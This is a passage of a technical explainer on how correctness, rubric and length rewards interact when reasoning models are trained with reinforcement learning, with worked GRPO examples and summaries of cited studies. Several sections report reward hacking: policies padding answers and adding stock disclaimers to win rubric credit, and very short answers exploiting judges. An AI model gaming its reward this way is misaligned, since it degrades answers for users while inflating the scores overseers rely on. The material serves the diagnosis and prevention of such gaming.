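# Length penalties combined with correctness and rubric rewards in training reasoning models

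## The three rewards and how they reach the model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Developers strengthen that habit with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, often has several parts. One part rewards a correct final answer. Another comes from a second language model that grades the text against a written checklist, or rubric. A third penalizes length, because each token (a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes as a unit) takes computing time, and a long answer also takes the reader more time.

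The three rewards affect output length differently. Most rubric items are met by including something, so an answer that covers more tends to meet more of them, while the length penalty favours shorter outputs. The correctness reward doesn't depend directly on length, but hard problems take more tokens to work through. Whoever sets the weights therefore also determines, sometimes unintentionally, how much the model reasons and how long its answers are.

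The *policy* is the model being trained. Its *response* is everything it writes for one prompt. The response begins with the *reasoning*, which users and graders usually do not see, and ends with the *answer*, which is written for the user.

### One training step

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At the start of each step, the policy writes a *group* of responses to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, with at most 1,024 tokens per response. Later work with rubrics uses smaller groups and longer responses.

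Software then scores each finished response with a single number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call this an outcome-level reward in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, meaning that every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the whole score.

Next, the trainer compares the scores within the group. If r₁ to r_G are the rewards of the G responses, then

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁…r_G)

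The *advantage* is how far a response's reward is above or below its group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so adding the same bonus to all responses changes nothing. If every response earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group unless a length term makes the rewards differ.

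Finally, the trainer updates the policy. For each token, it multiplies the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one by the advantage, then adjusts the weights to raise the sum of these products. It clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far one batch can move the policy, and many setups add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If 2,000 of a response's 6,000 tokens are repetition, training reinforces them as much as the decisive step, and the model learns to repeat itself less only if responses with less repetition earn higher rewards over many groups. *DeepSeekMath* also averages the loss over each response's tokens, so at equal advantage, a token in a 6,000-token response has a quarter of the weight of a token in a 1,500-token response.

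### What each reward depends on

A program assigns the *correctness reward*. It extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Nothing else in the response affects this reward, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful derivation.

The *rubric reward* comes from a *judge*, a language model that grades responses during training. For each prompt there is a list of criteria with weights, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid, and the judge gives a yes or no on each. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

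q = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 for stating the dose, 3 for naming the side effects and −2 for recommending a needless test. An answer that only states the dose scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.70, where the 2 is for not recommending the test. An empty answer also gets that 2, so it scores 0.20.

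That free credit depends on the formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts the weight of each fault committed, divides by the positive weights alone and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. With this formula, the same two answers score 0.625 and 0. The difference could matter under a length penalty, since the shortest possible answer also receives the smallest penalty. In the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, every weight was positive, so they never used the negative half of their formula.

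*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids negative weights by wording pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"). It gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. Meeting three optional criteria earns 0.9, nearly enough to make up for missing an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, and it is one reason a weighted sum can reward extra text. Compensation happens most easily with *presence-based criteria*, which an answer satisfies by including something.

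A rubric reward is a *graded reward*, meaning it can take many values, while a correctness check has only two. It can therefore distinguish between correct responses, but it also lets small differences in wording affect the training signal.

A *length term* is any part of the reward that depends on the number of tokens: a penalty, a bonus for brevity, a limit or a minimum. It usually counts the whole response, including the reasoning, while the judge usually reads only the answer. The policy can therefore shorten its reasoning without losing rubric points, as long as the answer doesn't get worse.

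Adding the rewards together is established practice. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses α times a right-or-wrong answer reward plus (1 − α) times a rubric reward. But a training run can also use all three rewards without applying them all to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement-learning stage in which reasoning and agent tasks carry an outcome reward and a length penalty, while general tasks carry prompt-specific rubrics; it mentions no length penalty for general tasks. Training on one kind of task may still affect responses to the other, since the same weights produce both, but no single response has its rubric score weighed against its length. The rest of this discussion is mostly about the harder case, where one response receives all three rewards.

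### A limit, a budget and a penalty

Papers use "length limit", "budget" and "penalty" loosely, and the three have different effects.

When a response reaches the *maximum generation length*, the software cuts it off, which is called *truncation*. This limit affects the reward through the correctness check, even if the reward formula doesn't include it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) explains that a response still writing at the limit never states its final answer, so the check marks it wrong. Similarly, a judge that uses all its tokens on thinking returns no verdict, so the solution loses a vote even though the judge didn't reject it.

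*DAPO* (2025) points out that penalising every truncated response can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Its simplest remedy is *overlong filtering*, which leaves truncated responses out of the training update instead of scoring them as failures.

A *token budget* is a stated number of tokens that a response may or should use. Designs differ in how they treat responses that miss the budget. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) distinguishes an exact mode, which penalises any departure from the target, from a maximum mode, which penalises only overshooting. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) uses no length penalty. It gives the policy 5,120 tokens for three problems together, so if the policy uses too many on an early problem, it may leave a later one unfinished and get no reward for it.

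A *length penalty* reduces the reward as the token count rises, either from the first token or past some threshold. A fully correct response that finishes well within the token limit can still lose reward. Published formulas differ a good deal in when the penalty starts and which responses it applies to, as discussed later.

### Four responses to one prompt

A small invented example makes the interaction concrete. The policy writes four responses, A to D, with a maximum generation length of 8,000 tokens. Let c be the correctness reward, q the rubric score and L the number of tokens, and let the reward be

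r = c + 0.5q − k(L/8000)

The number k sets the strength of the length penalty, and a response that used all 8,000 tokens would lose k. Without the length term, the reward is the *V-Rubrics* blend with α at two thirds, multiplied by 1.5.

| Response | c | q | L | Reward at k = 0 | Reward at k = 0.2 | Reward at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 6,000 | 1.450 | 1.300 | 1.225 |
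| B | 1 | 0.70 | 3,000 | 1.350 | 1.275 | 1.238 |
| C | 1 | 0.60 | 1,500 | 1.300 | 1.263 | 1.244 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 | 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.250 |

A's rubric score is 0.30 higher than C's, which adds 0.15 to its reward. A is also 4,500 tokens longer, which subtracts 0.5625k. The two rewards are equal when k = 0.15/0.5625, or about 0.267. A ranks first below that value, and C ranks first above it. B never ranks first alone because the rubric score rises at the same rate from C to B as from B to A, by 0.10 per 1,500 additional tokens. When A and C tie, B ties with them, and all three correct responses receive a reward of 1.25.

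How much the switch matters depends on the rest of the group. These are the advantages just below and just above the crossing, with the wrong response D in the group and without it:

| Response | k = 0.2, with D | k = 0.3, with D | k = 0.2, without D | k = 0.3, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.63 | +0.55 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | +0.57 | +0.58 | −0.27 | +0.27 |
| C | +0.54 | +0.60 | −1.07 | +1.07 |
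| D | −1.73 | −1.73 | – | – |

With D present, the update mostly rewards correctness, and training reinforces all three correct responses by nearly the same amount whether k is 0.2 or 0.3. Without D, as happens once the policy solves the problem every time, the rewards differ only by a few hundredths. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation scales these gaps up to full-size advantages, so raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the 6,000-token response from strongly encouraged to equally strongly discouraged.

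*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version: an added length term has a fixed weight in the advantage and can dominate it even when the task reward barely differs within the group. The effect is much weaker under the rule in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. With that rule, A's advantage in the group without D would still change sign, but only from about +0.02 to −0.01.

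Judge noise adds to the fragility. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* paraphrased answers without changing their meaning, the rubric reward changed by about one point in a hundred. A change of that size would shift r by 0.005 here, and the gap between A and C is only 0.009 at k = 0.25.

The example also shows how the three devices of the previous section differ. Suppose k is zero and the maximum generation length drops to 5,000 tokens. A is cut off before its final answer, so c falls to 0 and the best response in the group becomes one of the worst. Overlong filtering would instead exclude A from the update. A budget of 5,000 tokens in maximum mode would penalize only A, for its last 1,000 tokens. The penalty in the formula applies to all four responses, including C, which has little left to cut.

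### Three outcomes to test for

*Compression* is the percentage by which a length term shortens responses relative to the same training without it. Papers often report it, but on its own it doesn't show whether the responses got worse.

Reasoning is truncated when it ends before the problem is solved. A hard length limit can cause this by cutting the response off, and a length penalty can cause it by teaching the model to stop early. In the second case, responses don't reach the limit, so the truncation doesn't show up in the logs. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a probable example. When a penalty starting at 8,000 tokens was added to a rubric reward, reasoning became much shorter, with a median of 4,012 tokens, and accuracy on CL-bench fell from 24.6 to 20.91. This is a single comparison, but the median was about half the length at which the penalty began, which is consistent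 with the model learning to stop early.

Padding is the opposite failure, in which a longer answer raises q without helping the reader. In the example, A's rubric score is 0.30 higher than C's, which might reflect useful detail or filler. Telling them apart requires more than q. It takes a measure that training did not optimise, such as a grader who works without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains were concentrated in completeness and presence-based criteria, while conciseness and factual correctness declined, which is roughly what we would expect from padding.

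The remaining possibility is that the combined reward peaks at an intermediate length. The correct responses among the four show no such peak, because the rubric score and the penalty both rise with length at a constant rate. A peak appears if the rubric gains diminish as responses get longer. For example, if B had scored 0.80 instead of 0.70, it would rank first for every k between about 0.13 and 0.53. The position of the peak depends on the weights as much as on the text, so the length that earns a policy the highest reward may not be the length a reader would want.

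## Measure how correctness and rubric rewards already change length

The four-response example used invented numbers in which the rubric score rose with length. In a real run, the designer has to find out whether each reward lengthens or shortens responses before adding a penalty. Some growth comes from reasoning that solves more problems, some from the loss formula, and some from the rubric or the judge. A length penalty acts on all of it equally. Some rewards also shorten responses, and a penalty would shorten them further.

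### Two sources of growth under a correctness reward

Responses often get longer when a policy trains on a correctness reward alone. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its responses lengthened throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. They may be partly right, because if extra steps solve more problems, longer responses earn above-average rewards and training reinforces them.

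Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause, which has nothing to do with solving problems. It lies in GRPO's averaging of the loss over each response's tokens, mentioned earlier. If Aᵢ is the advantage of response i and Lᵢ is its length in tokens, then

weight of one token in response i = Aᵢ / Lᵢ

if Aᵢ < 0, push against one token = |Aᵢ| / Lᵢ, which falls as Lᵢ rises

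Dividing by response length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong response. Among correct responses, it favours the short ones. Training therefore tends to make correct responses shorter and wrong ones longer.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They ran the training once with GRPO and once with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response's length and drops the division by the group's standard deviation. In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses on the evaluation benchmarks much shorter.

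The growth that remains after the correction is a rough estimate of the useful growth. It's rough because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in all five open-source implementations they checked of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. These included the libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl. PPO's formula has no such division, and they suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

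### A dispute about the explanation

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, reject this account. A longer response has a larger denominator, they point out, but it also has more tokens in the sum above it. That is correct for the response as a whole. The table compares two wrong responses with the same advantage, one of 4,000 tokens and one of 1,000:

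| The loss is divided by | Push on one token, long relative to short | Push on the whole response, long relative to short |
|---|---|---|
| the response's own length (GRPO) | ¼ | 1 |
| all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 1 | 4 |
| a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 4 |

The objection is right that GRPO's total push against a long failure is no weaker than against a short one, so the claim needs rewording. But its substance mostly holds, because an update that follows the gradient of expected reward gives every token the same weight at equal advantage, and by that standard GRPO pushes against the long failure only a quarter as hard as it should.

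Fatemi and colleagues propose a different mechanism. Every finished response ends with a token that stops generation. When the response is wrong, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss, so the policy becomes less likely to stop there. This holds with or without the division by length. Their theorem also covers correct responses, which make stopping more likely. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the two effects partly cancel, and the net effect depends on where the correct and wrong responses end.

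Their experiments don't establish that minimising the loss makes responses longer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received the same negative reward. The loss fell as responses grew, which they take as evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. But their PPO loss also averages over the response's length, so a fixed penalty is divided by a larger number as responses grow, and the loss falls whatever causes the growth.

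GRPO had the opposite effect on four unsolvable problems, where outputs collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model (the KL penalty) remained. Fatemi and colleagues think outputs shrank because shorter ones incur less of that penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes the same pressure toward short outputs in PPO training, where the KL penalty builds up token by token, and adds a length bonus to offset it. The KL penalty can therefore act as a length penalty, although it isn't intended as one.

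### When a correctness reward shortens responses

A correctness reward can shorten responses without a length penalty when the policy sometimes solves the training problems. Fatemi and colleagues trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with PPO on eight MATH problems. Average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger one.

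The averages make the result look better than it is because a large gain on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science test, raises them. Both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. The authors also chose checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy.

If a designer had added a length penalty to these runs and compared the trained models with the starting ones, they would have credited the penalty with savings of 40% to 54% that happened without it. Measuring compression as defined earlier avoids this mistake.

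Problem difficulty also affects how length changes. In another experiment, Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with initial solve rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16. Length fell as accuracy rose in all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. They expect length to keep growing for longer when a dataset contains many problems the model can't solve. A pilot run on easy problems could therefore show length falling when it would grow on the harder problems in the full run.

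Only a comparison between responses to the same prompt shows whether extra tokens helped. Averages over a whole test mix easy and hard problems, and hard problems tend to produce both long responses and wrong answers. On MATH500, a 500-problem test, the smaller distilled model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong, but that gap can partly reflect the difficulty of the problems.

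### What later work has corrected

Training code now offers several replacements for GRPO's per-response average. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens with equal advantage get equal weight across the group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, lists seven other methods besides Dr. GRPO that omit length normalization. Some experiments still use GRPO's average. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared normalization schemes on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that wrong responses were considerably longer than correct ones under GRPO's per-response average.

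If every response to one prompt is twice as long as every response to another, DAPO's formula gives each token in the longer group half the weight of a token in the shorter group, whereas a constant weights them equally. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model with a composite reward, uses DAPO's rule but computes the total over the local batch, so a token's weight also varies slightly with the batch size on each device.

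Correcting the length artefact doesn't necessarily change what the model learns to solve. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses, which should favour shorter outputs under GRPO, with training on only wrong ones, which should favour longer outputs. When the authors repeated the experiment with the corrected loss, the performance trends stayed the same.

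According to the survey, the KL penalty is the third thing Dr. GRPO removes. That penalty also affects length, so if a comparison of the old and new loss formulas drops it from only one run, its effect can't be separated from that of the denominator.

### How a rubric reward lengthened answers

The most detailed evidence on how rubric rewards change length comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes no separate reasoning, so all the growth in length they measured was in text that the judge reads. They trained it with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using the rubric score as the reward. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, each with at most 2,000 tokens.

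In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but was not used in training. On individual criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge agreed 92% of the time in both.

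To see what the rubrics rewarded, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither category. Specific factual assertions alone made up 49.4%, lists of items 17.9%, style 11.3% and safety disclaimers 8.4%.

In the medical run with the strong judge, average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence-based weight that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A stock sentence advising the reader to see a doctor can satisfy many of the disclaimer criteria and is probably the easiest way to gain credit by adding text.

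Length grew more with the weak judge than with the stronger one, by 4.1-fold against 2.8-fold in medicine and 2.4-fold against 1.6-fold in science. One plausible reason is that the weak judge gave about seven times as much credit that the whole panel rejected. Some of that credit went to answers that only touched on the right topic, and accepting such answers makes extra text more likely to raise the reward. At roughly four characters per token, a 4.1-fold increase would also put the average close to the 2,000-token limit, so length might have grown further under a higher limit.

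The judges disagreed sharply about whether the longer answers were better. When they graded against the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the same three models graded without the rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also scored both models from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The table gives the scores on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

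| Dimension | Medical prompts: base | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: base | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

However, the grading without a rubric favored shorter answers. Judges had to give a conciseness score and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to score factual correctness by the number of errors, with five or more earning the lowest score. On such a scale, an answer three times as long loses points even if the same proportion of its claims is true.

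That may explain much of the result for factual correctness. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but had about the same error rate (−0.01). The 78.4% is good evidence that a reader who values brevity would prefer the base model, but weaker evidence that the trained model's individual claims became less accurate.

The link between presence-based criteria and length is also correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared eight checkpoints on 500 prompts and subtracted each prompt's average to remove differences in difficulty between prompts. Length then correlated at 0.53 with presence-based satisfaction and at about zero with absence-based satisfaction. But length and presence-based satisfaction both rose over training, so they would correlate to some extent even if neither caused the other. Retraining with a rebalanced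 rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step, would test for causation.

HealthBench doesn't provide that test either. Its rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on presence-based criteria, and the trained policy's answers grew less there, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. But the rubrics' better balance can't have caused the smaller increase, because the same policy was answering different questions and hadn't been trained on the HealthBench rubrics.

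Each configuration also had only one training seed, so the exact growth factors could change in a repeat run. The upward trend looks more reliable, since length grew in all four runs.

### Length bias in the judge itself

A judge may also favour longer responses regardless of the rubric's criteria. The clearest recent measurements of this bias come from reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give a response a single score, usually without a rubric.

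Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem, they had a language model write a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

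None of the five models passed. An older model based on DeBERTa usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

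It is therefore unsafe to assume that a judge favours length. If it already marks down long answers, a length penalty penalises the same tokens twice. These results may not carry over directly to rubric judges, which answer a series of narrow yes-or-no questions. Padding is less likely to sway a judge that only has to say whether an answer states the correct dose, but the false credits from the weak judge in the Scale AI study show that narrow questions do not fully prevent this.

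Fein and colleagues also warn that corrections for length bias often rely on statistics pooled across prompts, and may not work when used to choose between answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the bias has to be measured within each prompt's group of answers.

### A judge reward that made responses shorter

Rubrics that list errors can have the opposite effect. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) collected wrong solutions from a model and had another language model turn them into a checklist of typical mistakes. During training, a judge read each response and returned 0 if it contained any mistake on the list and 1 otherwise. Because the list contains only mistakes, an extra step can't earn credit, but it gives the judge another place to find a mistake.

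They trained Qwen3-4B this way on about 1,400 competition mathematics problems, after supervised training that had already left its responses brief. Response length dropped sharply around the point where the model scored best on the training data. They suggest that the drop may partly explain why high scores from the judge didn't carry over well to correct answers on new problems.

A very short response is an obvious way to exploit such a reward, much like the empty answer that collected free credit for avoiding faults in the first section. The researchers responded with the length term

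max(0, (200 − ξ) / 200)

The paper does not define ξ, but if it is the response's length in tokens, the term is 1 for an empty response and zero from 200 tokens upwards. The paper describes adding the term to the reward, which taken literally would reward the policy for writing almost nothing. But it also calls the term a penalty that discourages overly short reasoning, so the term must be subtracted. A correct-looking response of 100 tokens would then keep half of its reward. This length penalty is in effect a minimum length.

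The term seems to have helped. The best validation accuracy was 4.7 points above the 15.2% reported for the same training without the term, and 3.8 points above the 16.1% reported for training with an automatic answer check, also without the term. These differences imply an accuracy of about 19.9%. The 4.7-point gain is about 16 of 340 validation problems, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so chance could explain a good part of it.

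The Scale AI policy's responses got longer and this one's got shorter, but the studies differed in their models, their tasks and the part of the response that the judge read, as well as in their rubrics. Rubrics with many presence-based criteria also don't always lengthen answers, as later examples show. Designers therefore have to measure whether their own rubric and judge lengthen or shorten responses.

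### Measuring each term in a pilot run

A pilot needs a few hundred prompts with the same mix of difficulty as the full run, and no length term.

1. Sample 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy and score them with each reward separately. Within each group, calculate the slope of the reward against length, Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)², and average the slopes over prompts. Multiplying by the reward's weight gives the reward gained per extra token. Among the three correct responses in the earlier example, the rubric term gained 0.033 per 1,000 tokens and the penalty cost 0.125k, which gives the same crossing point of k = 0.267. Keep separate counts for the reasoning and the answer.

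2. Test the judge without training anything. Rewrite about a hundred answers at two or three times their length without adding information, grade both versions and count the verdicts that change. Grade some empty and one-line answers too. If padding raises the score, or an empty answer scores well, fix the judge or the rubric first.

3. Train three short runs from the same checkpoint, using correctness alone, the rubric alone, and both together. Use a constant denominator in the loss, and keep the KL penalty and the maximum generation length the same throughout. Run at least two seeds of each. The slopes from the first step describe only responses that the starting policy already writes, while these runs show what it learns to write.

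4. If the training library uses GRPO's per-response average, repeat the correctness run with that setting. The difference in length between the two versions is the size of the artefact.

5. Plot length and reward over time, with separate curves for correct, wrong and truncated responses. If length keeps rising after the correctness reward has levelled off, and mostly in wrong responses, look at the loss formula before reaching for a penalty. For the rubric runs, have a grader compare early and late answers without seeing the rubric, once with a prompt that asks about conciseness and once with a prompt that doesn't mention length. If the late answers lose only under the first prompt, the grader objects to their length and not to their content.

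## Choose a length term for tasks with a right answer

If responses in a pilot run get longer but accuracy doesn't improve, the next step is to choose a length term. This is easiest for tasks with a checkable answer, because the reward can treat the lengths of correct and wrong responses differently. Most of the standard formulas date from the first half of 2025. Since then, researchers have mainly tested or repaired them, or questioned whether the choice of formula matters much.

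### One notation and one example

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* writes most of these formulas in a common form:

reward = C + λS

C is the correctness term and S is the length term. The factor λ sets which responses S applies to and how strongly. For example, setting λ to 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones applies S only to correct responses. The same paper also proposes LASER, described below.

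*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a policy writes six responses to one prompt. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and the wrong ones have 2,800, 3,200 and 3,800. The table compares the formulas by giving each response's GRPO advantage under several length terms. A wrong answer scores −1 under LEASH and 0 in the other rows.

| Length term | Correct, 2,000 | Correct, 2,500 | Correct, 4,000 | Wrong, 2,800 | Wrong, 3,200 | Wrong, 3,800 |
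|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Hard limit of 3,500 tokens | +1.41 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Kimi k1.5 | +1.48 | +1.12 | +0.06 | −0.65 | −0.79 | −1.22 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | +1.09 | +1.04 | +0.86 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 1 | +1.58 | +1.14 | −0.17 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| LASER, target 3,000, bonus 0.5 | +1.21 | +1.21 | +0.49 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
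| LEASH, target 3,000, λ = 0.2 | +1.02 | +1.02 | +0.95 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

### A hard limit

The simplest length term is a maximum generation length well below what the policy normally writes, with truncated responses counted as failures. In the common notation, C is 0, λ is 1 and S does all the work:

S = the correctness reward, if L ≤ limit

S = the reward for a wrong answer, if L > limit

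A correct response within the limit loses nothing, however close it comes. For wrong responses the limit changes nothing except the computing cost.

The LASER paper compares several length terms by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with each one on the same 40,000 competition problems. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent and average tokens. The last column averages four mathematics tests, including the two shown.

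| Length term | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.9 / 5,042 | 28.9 / 15,956 | 56.9 / 10,177 |
| Hard limit, 8,192 | 81.8 / 1,795 | 24.8 / 4,465 | 55.3 / 2,915 |
| Hard limit, 4,096 | 77.7 / 1,054 | 19.2 / 2,481 | 49.4 / 1,646 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 78.1 / 1,135 | 28.1 / 5,628 | 54.7 / 3,085 |
| L1-Max, budget 4,096 | 79.7 / 875 | 20.0 / 1,718 | 51.4 / 1,245 |
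| LASER, target 4,096 | 83.9 / 1,914 | 31.0 / 5,915 | 58.7 / 3,636 |
| LASER-D, lowest target 4,096 | 84.2 / 1,872 | 34.2 / 5,750 | 60.3 / 3,520 |

The 8,192-token limit cut response length by 71% and lowered the average score by 1.6 points, but it lowered the AIME score by 4.1 points. Before training, more than 75% of the model's AIME responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, so the limit mostly affected the hard problems. A 4,096-token limit reduced the model's AIME score by a third.

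The table has no run trained on correctness alone, so some of the shortening and some of LASER's accuracy gain may come from the reinforcement learning itself.

ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, tightens the token limit in three stages instead of imposing the final one at once. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) re-tested a released 1.5B checkpoint trained with limits of 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 tokens. Allowed up to 32,768 tokens at test time, the checkpoint averaged 5,369 on four competition sets, 65.9% fewer than the starting model, and scored 1.7 points lower. The average could be well above 2,000 because the limit applied only in training.

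These early results made hard limits look crude, and researchers responded with more elaborate formulas. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the optimiser was to blame. They kept the hard limit and fixed three faults in the training:

1. Truncation makes rewards noisier. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the variance of the advantages at the start of training was 0.40, compared with 0.29 at 16,000. They still subtract the group's average reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On a 7B model, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO's rule. Under the batch rule it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points higher at a similar length.
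2. GRPO's clipping removes about 1% of tokens from the update, and many of these are words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping bound kept more of them in.
3. At the start, nearly half of the prompts had no successful response among 16, mostly because of truncation. Later, close to 40% had 16 successes. Neither kind of group has any differences to learn from, so the researchers discarded them and drew new prompts. Without this step, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens under a limit of 4,000 and left half of its allowance unused.

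Liu and colleagues report that all three changes together made responses over 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy. When they combined other length penalties with the same training recipe, the penalties moved the model along the trade-off between length and accuracy but did not improve the trade-off.

If that holds generally, a team should fix its optimiser before it compares formulas. But the evidence comes from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the recipe also depends on training data. With a small public dataset, responses became 55% shorter but accuracy fell on some tasks. Selectively merging the trained weights with the original ones recovered the accuracy and kept responses 47% shorter.

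### DAPO's soft overlong punishment

A hard limit gives no warning. A correct response one token below it earns full reward, and one token above it earns nothing. *DAPO* puts a ramp in front of the limit. With its published thresholds, the term added to the correctness reward is

0, if L ≤ 16,384

(16,384 − L) / 4,096, if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480

−1, if L > 20,480

Without this term, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At 18,432 tokens, halfway up the ramp, a correct response earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns −1.5. A correct response that finishes just under the limit still earns about 0, more than any wrong response earns.

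This term is meant to keep responses from running into the length limit. It does not encourage brevity in general, since a 16,000-token response receives no penalty. In *DAPO*'s list of cumulative improvements, adding the term raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41, or about one more problem in 30. The gain might have been different if the developers had added their techniques in another order.

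### The dispute over overlong filtering

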